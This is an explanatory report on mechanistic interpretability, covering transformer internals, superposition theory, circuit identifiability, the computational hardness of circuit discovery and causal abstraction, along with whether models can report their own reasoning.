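# Can the reasoning inside a large language model be recovered, by us or by the model itself?

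## Weights, activations and what it means to recover a line of reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a model to write, by predicting a word or a piece of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating. The model makes its predictions with a neural network, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions with some simple nonlinear steps in between. Nobody writes the rules the network follows. Developers need only design the training process, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

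When a model solves a problem, no document describes the process inside it that produced the answer. Researchers can try to work out that process by studying the network's numbers, an approach called interpretability. They can also ask the model, which will readily give a fluent explanation. The evidence on how far to trust either source is hard to understand without knowing the basics of how a network works.

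### From a prompt to the next word

Given the prompt "Ada Quill wrote to the bank, and the bank wrote back to Ada", a language model will very likely continue with "Quill". The model is a transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; suppose that each word in the example is one token. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one list of numbers for each position in the text. Every later part of the network reads from this stream and adds to it. The numbers in the lookup table are weights, which are set during training and don't change with the prompt. The numbers the network computes while processing this sentence are activations, and a different sentence would produce different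 ones.

A transformer stacks its operations in layers, often dozens of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this that, for the second layer and without a rescaling step, comes to

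h₂ = h₁ + attention(h₁) + MLP(h₁ + attention(h₁))

where h₁ is the residual stream after the first layer and h₂ the stream after the second. The plus signs matter. The stream at any depth equals the embeddings plus everything that earlier parts have written, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

Attention runs several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the list at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the final "Ada", the head takes the dot product of the query at that position with the key at each position up to and including it. It divides each product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then converts the resulting scores into positive shares that sum to one. Finally, it mixes the values in those shares and adds the result to the stream.

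Researchers have worked out how a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs handles repeated names like this one. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" writes at each position some information about the token just before it, so the stream at the first "Quill" contains a trace of "Ada". In the second layer, an "induction head" at the final "Ada" computes a query that matches this trace, so it attends mostly to "Quill" and copies the information there. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour, and this one is called the induction circuit. Barez and colleagues caution that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, though the principle still holds.

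The MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the weights for one unit, called a neuron. To get the neuron's activation, which is a single number, the MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream, adds a constant from the bias b₁, and applies a simple function σ that may, for instance, turn negative values into zero. W₂ then maps the activations back to the stream. MLPs often retrieve facts, so they would matter more if the prompt had asked for the capital of Peru.

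After the last layer, the network multiplies the final position's list by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Quill" gets the highest score, although the computation never contained a line stating that Ada's surname is Quill.

### Codes in which no unit stands for anything

A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed one, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Three units are enough to show the difference.

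| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Somebody who watches unit 1 alone sees it respond to kettles and to tigers. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Yet the code loses nothing. The sum unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 equals 2 for tiger and 0 for the other two items, so a later part of the network can pick out tigers by reading all three units with the weights (1, −1, 1). A combination of this sort is a direction in the space of activations, and a property that a network represents, often as a direction, is a feature. (Networks may hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.)

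Now suppose that the later part should respond to Tuesday as well as to tiger. The weights that achieve this are (0, 0, 2). All three weights have changed, and no single one holds the response to Tuesday. Hinton and colleagues describe memory in such networks similarly. They say that the network can re-create a pattern from its connection strengths, but that the pattern exists nowhere while it is inactive. They also say that nobody can locate a particular memory, because each connection helps to store many patterns.

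### An argument that there is nothing to find

In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* drew a drastic conclusion from this kind of coding. It starts with the common-sense view that beliefs are separate states, each with a meaning and each able to cause something on one occasion but not on another. The paper calls this propositional modularity. In its example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether he reached this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

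They then trained a network for which, they argue, such a question has no answer. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, and learned to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Training stopped when the output exceeded 0.9 for every true proposition and stayed below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised, affirming "Cats have legs", which was not among its training examples. Network B learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between A and B were many and widespread, and no identifiable part corresponded to the new proposition, whereas in a model that stores facts separately, one could point to the addition. Any answer from Network A draws on many weights and units, each of which bears on many propositions, so they argue that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a part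 in a given answer.

The thesis was that if human memory works like this, beliefs as commonly understood do not exist. If the same argument applies to language models, the question "Which piece of knowledge led to this answer?" has no answer, and no instrument could ever find one.

Critics replied that the network might store its propositions separately, in a form that casual inspection misses. A word processor, for example, can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues granted that they had no argument to rule this out and that discovering such a form of storage would seriously undermine their case, but they put the burden of proof on the critics. The three-unit code suggests what such a discovery would look like, since a particular sum, rather than any single unit, stands for tiger. Much of interpretability research is a search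 for sums like that one.

They also rejected the suggestion that a belief might be a pattern of activation, because beliefs last for years while activation patterns last only as long as the input. This objection hardly applies to recovering reasoning, because the reasoning behind one output is also brief, and activations are the natural place to look for it.

### Two kinds of black box

People often call AI systems black boxes, but they can mean two different things. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet sees only the text that goes in and comes out, because the company keeps the weights private. An engineer at the company can inspect every weight and activation and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce the outputs they do, according to Beisbart's encyclopedia entry *Epistemology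 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Publishing the weights would solve the customer's problem but not the engineer's. *How the machine thinks* similarly distinguishes corporate or state secrecy from opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms, and lists technical illiteracy as a further source of opacity.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, quoted in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". A process can therefore be opaque to one person but not to another, and a new method may make it understandable later. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (2022), go further and let the meaning of "opacity" depend on the context and on what its users are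 trying to do. The agent also need not be human. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time, and the running copy of a model also lacks insight into its own machinery. Experiments can test the claim about the model's own insight.

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Søgaard argues that we can't say why a network gives a particular output because the network is so large. He starts from models that anyone can follow, such as a small decision tree (a nested series of if-then questions), and considers, one at a time, the properties that might make a model opaque. Continuous quantities don't make a small tree hard to follow, and neither do nonlinear steps, which simple tax systems also have, but millions of nested questions do.

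Network A suggests that size is only part of the problem. By a simple count it has 73 weights and biases, and a patient person could do all its arithmetic on paper without finding the proposition that dogs have fur. The steps in such a small network can be followed, but they don't come labelled with what they represent. Boge makes a related point that computer simulations can also be too complex to follow in detail, but AI adds a further dimension of opacity. Søgaard reports the idea as a distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned. The concepts needed to describe a network's steps may also be unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces in which 9 + 5 = 2. It used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

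### Three questions about one pathway

In this report, an output's reasoning pathway is the chain of internal states and operations that caused it. For "Quill" in the small transformer, the pathway runs from the trace of "Ada" through the matching query to the copied surname. Recovering a pathway means identifying those states and operations correctly. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for this kind of understanding. Someone who has it can predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

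Discussions of the subject tend to run three questions together:

- Can an outsider recover the pathway from the weights and activations?
- Can the model report the pathway when somebody asks?
- Does the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, its chain of thought, show the pathway?

Suppose a user asks the model why it wrote "Quill", and it replies that Ada's surname appeared earlier in the text. The reply is true, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who had read the prompt could have given it. The dispute is about the "privileged access hypothesis". Barez and colleagues formulate it as the claim that a model can, under suitable prompting, access internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. Evidence for it has to come from cases where the answer can't be inferred from the text.

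Hinton and colleagues long ago gave a reason to be cautious about such reports. They observed that in a distributed memory, the same process produces both genuine recall and plausible reconstruction. A true memory is a pattern that is stable because it occurred before, while a confabulation is stable because of how the network stored other patterns. The subject may be unable to tell them apart. Hinton and colleagues were writing about human memory and small networks, so for language models this is only a warning.

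The words of a model's written reasoning go back into the network as input and can shape the answer, but the text may not include everything that shaped it. The three questions can therefore have different answers for the same model. A model might write out its reasoning accurately and completely without having access to its own activations. Or researchers might trace a circuit in a model whose remarks about itself only repeat textbook descriptions of transformers.

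### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. Given thousands of prompts, half of which contain a surname, they might find that a weighted sum of one layer's activations distinguishes the two halves. The information is then present in that layer, but the model may not use it, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that have no effect on later layers. A complex probe can also score well by fitting noise. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels reveals little about the network.

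To find out what a model uses, researchers change an activation and watch the output. In an ablation, they set a neuron or a head to zero or to its average value, or remove a direction. Removing the tiger direction from the tiger pattern (1, 0, 1) leaves (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), for which unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 equals zero. The same operation leaves the patterns for kettle and Tuesday unchanged. If a behaviour breaks down after an ablation, the ablated part was necessary for it. The part may still have mattered if the behaviour survives, because large networks often carry the same information along several routes.

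Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. Adding two-thirds of the tiger direction to the kettle pattern raises the tiger sum to 2, the value it has for a tiger. As a side effect, the sum that picks out kettles (unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3) falls from 2 to 4/3. In real models, researchers often average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as those a model refuses and those it answers, and steer with the difference. If the model then refuses more often, the direction influences refusal. But the model may ordinarily arrive at a refusal some other way, so Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of influence but not, by itself, as an explanation.

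Patching replaces a state with one from another run. For example, researchers can give the model a second prompt in which the correspondent is Ada Moss, save the activations midway through the network at the position of "Moss", and insert them at the position of "Quill" while the model processes the original sentence. If the model now writes "Moss", the inserted state carried information about the surname that the model used. Researchers can also test a whole circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. If the behaviour persists, the circuit was sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

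Research on the three questions uses several kinds of evidence, which differ in how widely they apply. Mathematical proofs hold for every network that meets their assumptions, but the networks in use may not meet them. To learn what an outsider can recover, researchers inspect single neurons, decompose activations into simpler parts and trace how a model produced individual answers. They test the chain of thought by comparing the written reasoning with factors that demonstrably changed the answer. To study self-report, they plant or alter an internal state and check whether the model's reports change accordingly, and they also train language models to translate activations into sentences. Audits of working systems show whether any of these methods finds problems that people need to know about.

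## The mathematics of many concepts sharing few neurons

The code for kettle, tiger and Tuesday fits three items into three units. A language model has to distinguish far more things, most of which rarely come up. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that language models store information about people with a modest public presence, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A network that reserved a dimension for each of these people would leave most of its dimensions idle nearly all the time. The theory of how a network could avoid this waste rests on two hypotheses.

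### More directions than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the directions, then the activations h for a given input are approximately

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where α₁ is the strength of feature 1 in that input. The dot product of h with φ₁ roughly measures α₁, and steering with φ₁ should change the model's behaviour accordingly. A famous early example came from word embeddings, where the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", lands near the list for "queen". On a strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works like this. Barez and colleagues find support only for a weaker version, on which some concepts do.

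If features also greatly outnumber dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis says, some must overlap, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Reading one feature with a dot product then picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference.

In a space with many dimensions, the overlaps can be very small. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras, so on average each is 1/d. Two random unit vectors therefore have a typical overlap of about 1/√d, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or 0.016. If we allow overlaps up to some small fixed size, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

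Interference adds up when several features are active at once, although random overlaps are as often negative as positive and partly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions. In a model with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference from 40 active features is typically about 0.1, which is small next to a feature of strength 1. If all 100,000 were active, it would be about 5, large enough to hide the feature. Superposition therefore keeps interference low only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

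### A network small enough to inspect

To see whether training would find such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues made small networks squeeze n features through d dimensions and then restore them. The input x is a list of n invented feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

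The matrix W has one column per feature, which gives that feature's direction in the d-dimensional space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, b adds a bias to each result, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features designated as important.

Without the ReLU, the network always kept the d most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. With it, the outcome depended on sparsity. A network with five features and two dimensions still kept only two features when all five were active in every input. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

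The ReLU matters because it prevents some interference from causing error. In a linear network, every overlap adds to the error, and this always cancels out the gain from an extra feature. But when only one feature is active, the ReLU sets any negative interference it causes to zero, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both features are active and cancel. This happens with probability p² and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing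 therefore has a lower error whenever p is below ½, and at p = 0.01 its error is 50 times smaller. However rare the features are, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either one, so a poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a network lacks the information.

In larger toy networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into a few regular shapes. Opposite pairs used half a dimension per feature, triangles two-thirds and pentagons two-fifths. Separate shapes lay at right angles to one another, so they didn't interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a quirk of the set-up. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, though the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other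 activation functions. A network can also use superposition and still leave features out, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls a partial representation. A feature that researchers fail to find may therefore be absent from the network.

### Five features in a plane

Superposition can represent five concepts in two dimensions, but the concepts then interfere with one another. In the pentagon arrangement, five unit vectors lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and all other pairs have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the interference between neighbours.

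| Active features (strength 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its own output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two outputs are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The network therefore recovers the right feature, but at reduced strength. Trained networks compensate by lengthening the vectors. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the output would be 1.

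Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. When both are active, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so both are read as zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. No other readout could fix this, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times direction 2, which is the same hidden state that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.618. Later layers would receive that same state, so the network would also compute as if feature 2 were present.

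Such collisions are rare if each feature is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with each feature active in 5 per cent of inputs. At that rate, no feature is active in 77 per cent of inputs and exactly one is active in 20 per cent. Only about 1 per cent have exactly two active features that are 144 degrees apart. The benefit of representing three extra features outweighs the occasional error, so training produces the pentagon.

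### Computing costs more than storing

So far the network has only had to store and recover features. Reasoning also requires computing new features from old ones, such as "the text mentions a bank and it mentions a river". If features are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute this AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. The question is whether a network can compute more ANDs than it has neurons, just as it can store more features than it has dimensions.

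Elhage and colleagues found that networks can compute with more features than they have neurons, at least approximately. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. An exact solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but every neuron served many when the features were very sparse.

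Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair among m features, up to a small error, with roughly m^(2/3) neurons. In the basic design, as Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both. Other active features activate some of these neurons by chance, but not many if the input is sparse.

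Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features takes far more resources than storing them. Suppose that one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. There are at least m′! such lists (m′ × (m′ − 1) × … × 1), and each needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is on the order of m′ log m′. For a million ANDs, this comes to about 18.5 million bits. A network that is n neurons wide, with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, has room for a number of bits proportional to n². It can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. By contrast, n neurons can store a number of features that is exponential in n, as long as the number active at once stays fixed. (If a fixed share of all features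 is active, Elhage and colleagues note, storage grows only in proportion to n.)

The pairwise network of Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than this limit would seem to allow. All pairs of m features make about m²/2 ANDs, for which the limit would require at least on the order of m neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, this is possible because the two results concern different tasks. A network that always computes every pair needs no bits to specify which pairs to compute, or in what order.

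For longer computations, Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up accumulated errors, and find that a network of width d can emulate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit reach a circuit width of nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links this larger width to thresholding after each stage, which turns approximate values back into exact ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness alone explains such gaps, because thresholding also makes any readout with an error below ½ exact.

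The newest bounds give exact constants. Li and colleagues consider m features with random directions, k of them active, and ask how wide the stored vector must be for a single layer to read every pairwise AND correctly. When k is very small compared with m, the required width approaches 2k log m dimensions with the best threshold. Requiring the expected number of errors to vanish doubles this, because ANDs that share a feature tend to fail together, and a rare bad draw can produce enough errors to dominate the average. With 100,000 features and 40 active, there are about five billion ANDs, and the fuller formulas give widths of roughly 6,700 to 9,700, depending on the threshold and the error criterion. But each AND has its own readout unit in this set-up, so the result concerns what one layer can read from a vector. A network of that width couldn't compute all five billion ANDs at once.

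None of these results guarantees that training will find such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a network had a lower error than one that computes ReLU perfectly for 50 features and ignores the others, and took this as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and found that it disappeared without the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a cleaner version of the task. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network learned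 all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. So even in a tiny network, the training objective can determine whether computation in superposition appears, and language model developers use neither of these objectives.

### Why single weights are hard to interpret

Suppose that direction 1 of the pentagon lies along the first axis. The five features then contribute 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309 to the first dimension. If a later neuron has a weight of 2 on this dimension, feature 1 raises its input by 2, features 2 and 5 each raise it by 0.618, and features 3 and 4 each lower it by 1.618. This single weight connects the neuron to all five features, and the neuron's weight on the second dimension changes its connections to features 2 to 5. The neuron's overall connection to a feature is the dot product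 of its whole list of weights with the feature's direction. Elhage and colleagues could calculate this because they had chosen the features, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

Even the axes may be arbitrary. Rotating all five directions by the same angle changes the numbers in W but not WᵀW, so the toy network behaves exactly as before. The residual stream has no special axes either. But inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are a more natural place to look for features.

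Adler and Shavit's construction is a good example because they know exactly what it computes. They start with large matrices that have clear functions. One unpacks the features, and another sends the two inputs of each AND to the same set of neurons. They then multiply these matrices together, and the finished network contains only the products, in which each weight is a sum over all the features. Someone who had only the finished network could inspect its weights one by one and never find an AND.

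This is why superposition came to look like the main obstacle to interpretability. With a complete list of feature directions, researchers could translate both activations and weights into understandable terms, which is what methods such as sparse autoencoders attempt. They could also check whether a model contains any feature related to, say, deception, whereas a partial list can't show that no such feature exists.

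### Do language models work this way?

The theory shows that superposition is possible and often advantageous, but not that language models use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A direct test would compare the number of features in a model with the number of dimensions, but nobody can count the features without knowing what they are.

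Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they have other possible causes. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found another cause in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and training may leave them there.

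Better evidence comes from a numerical prediction. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that if features in a model of width d overlap like random directions, with squared overlaps averaging 1/d, the model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/d. Open-weight language models came close, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 where the theory predicts 1. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis treated tokens as the features and examined only the final matrix that scores them, not the middle layers, where most of a model's reasoning presumably happens.

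In its basic form, the toy model also assumes that features occur independently. Real features don't; for example, "mentions a bank" and "mentions a loan" often occur together. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that when features are correlated, overlap can help a network reconstruct them, and that their directions form clusters and cycles similar to those reported in language models. In such cases the overlap carries information about how concepts are related, and a method that treats it as noise would lose that information.

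A more basic objection is that some features may not be single directions. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample, including features spread over interacting subspaces, and mention a proposal that some features are by-products of circuits and have no separate representation. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts in language models take up several dimensions and that some quantities vary along curves. They add that nobody yet knows how common such cases are.

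For example, a network doing clock arithmetic can place the twelve hours around a circle, with hour a at the point (cos 30a°, sin 30a°), and add hours with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The small transformer that learned modular addition used a code of this kind. Neither coordinate alone can identify most hours. Neighbouring hours overlap by cos 30° ≈ 0.87. That much overlap would cause severe interference between unrelated features, but here it reflects how close nine o'clock is to ten. A method that assumes one direction per feature might find twelve separate hours and miss the circle the network uses to add them.

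## Proofs about the limits of reading a network

Even someone who knew every feature in a network and could change any activation might not be able to tell how the network reached an answer. Several mechanisms may fit the evidence equally well, or the search for one may take too long. A flexible enough method may find whatever mechanism a researcher looks for, and somebody may have hidden the mechanism on purpose. Researchers have proved or formally argued that each of these four problems can occur, but each result depends on assumptions that a real language model may not meet.

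### One task, six circuits

Take the task "exclusive or": given two statements a and b, answer yes if exactly one of them is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network with four neurons can do this as follows:

n₁ = ReLU(a − b)

n₂ = ReLU(b − a)

n₃ = ReLU(a + b)

n₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄

It answers yes if the output is above ½.

| a | b | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Output | Answer |
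|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

To find the circuit responsible, a researcher might set some neurons to zero and check whether the rest still give all four answers. The pair n₁ and n₂ does, and so does the pair n₃ and n₄. In total, six of the 16 possible sets of neurons work. If a circuit can't contain any unnecessary neurons, only those two pairs remain, and they share no neurons and use different algorithms. The first pair detects "a without b" and "b without a", and either is enough. The second detects "at least one" and rules out "both".

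A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Neuron n₃ equals the number of true statements, and n₄ equals 1 when adding a and b in binary produces a carry. Then n₃ − 2n₄ is the last binary digit of the sum. So the same two neurons can be described as doing logic or arithmetic.

Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested for this in small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found multiple circuits with zero error, multiple interpretations of each circuit and multiple algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

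### Rival circuits in language models

A counting argument suggests that large models should have this problem too. Suppose that 30 components each add between 0 and 1 to the score for an answer. They form about a billion subsets, whose totals lie between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into steps of 0.001, each step contains an average of about 36,000 totals. Many subsets therefore produce almost the same score, and if the right answer leads by a large enough margin, they also produce the same answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) develops this idea into a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour to within a small error. The proof relates this result to superposition and to the margin.

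Tests on trained language models give more mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models (a family of open models built for research) with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a standard experiment would identify as the cause of an answer and tested every subset of them. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident.

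That study also found that two ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, produced completely conflicting results for the same neurons. According to *Position* (2026), a researcher who patches activations assumes that the chosen components account for every causal route and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route.

### What an exhaustive search would cost

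The four-neuron network has only 16 sets of neurons to check. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help much, because a network with 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten.

A cleverer method might avoid checking every set. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated which questions such a method could answer. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are also components of transformers, and treated each neuron as a unit. They proved that many of these questions are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no algorithm can answer an NP-hard question for every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's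 size.

| Question | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Which small circuit is sufficient for the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder still) |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output when ablated? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which small set overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one known indispensable neuron? | Tractable | Open |

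Finding a circuit that works for a single input is hard, but a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it. Checking that a circuit works for every possible input may be infeasible, because an input of 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ combinations. Counting the sufficient circuits would show how far an explanation is from unique, but this is also intractable.

Accepting approximate answers doesn't make the hard searches tractable. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one. They also ruled out four other kinds of approximation, including algorithms that are right with high probability. Finding a sufficient circuit under a given size also remains intractable when that size is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights.

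The last question in the table is easy because it requires only a sufficient circuit with at least one indispensable neuron. To find such a circuit, we can remove neurons in some order until the answer changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one removed is indispensable to it. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0, removing n₄, n₃ and n₂ leaves n₁, which suffices for the answer yes. Removing n₁, n₂ and n₄ instead leaves n₃, which also suffices. But n₁ alone gives the wrong answer when only b is true, and n₃ alone gives the wrong answer when both are true. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a widely used automated method, which goes through components one at a time and removes those with little effect, is suited to this easier question. They say this helps explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs other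 than those used to find them.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, a strategy based on a theory called causal abstraction. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave a mango to". A model should continue with "Juana". One algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

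To test whether a model uses that algorithm, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to represent the algorithm's intermediate result, "first" or "second". The researchers run the model on one sentence, replace those numbers with the ones from another sentence, convert the list back into activations and let the model finish. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the model's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

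Most researchers use linear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a map with perfect accuracy exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
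- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's intermediate result from them and write it into the new list. If a swap leaves that result unchanged, the output is already correct. If the swap changes it, the list now contains a combination that no single input produces, and the map can convert this combination into any activations that lead to the required output. Researchers would then credit the network with a computation that the map performs.

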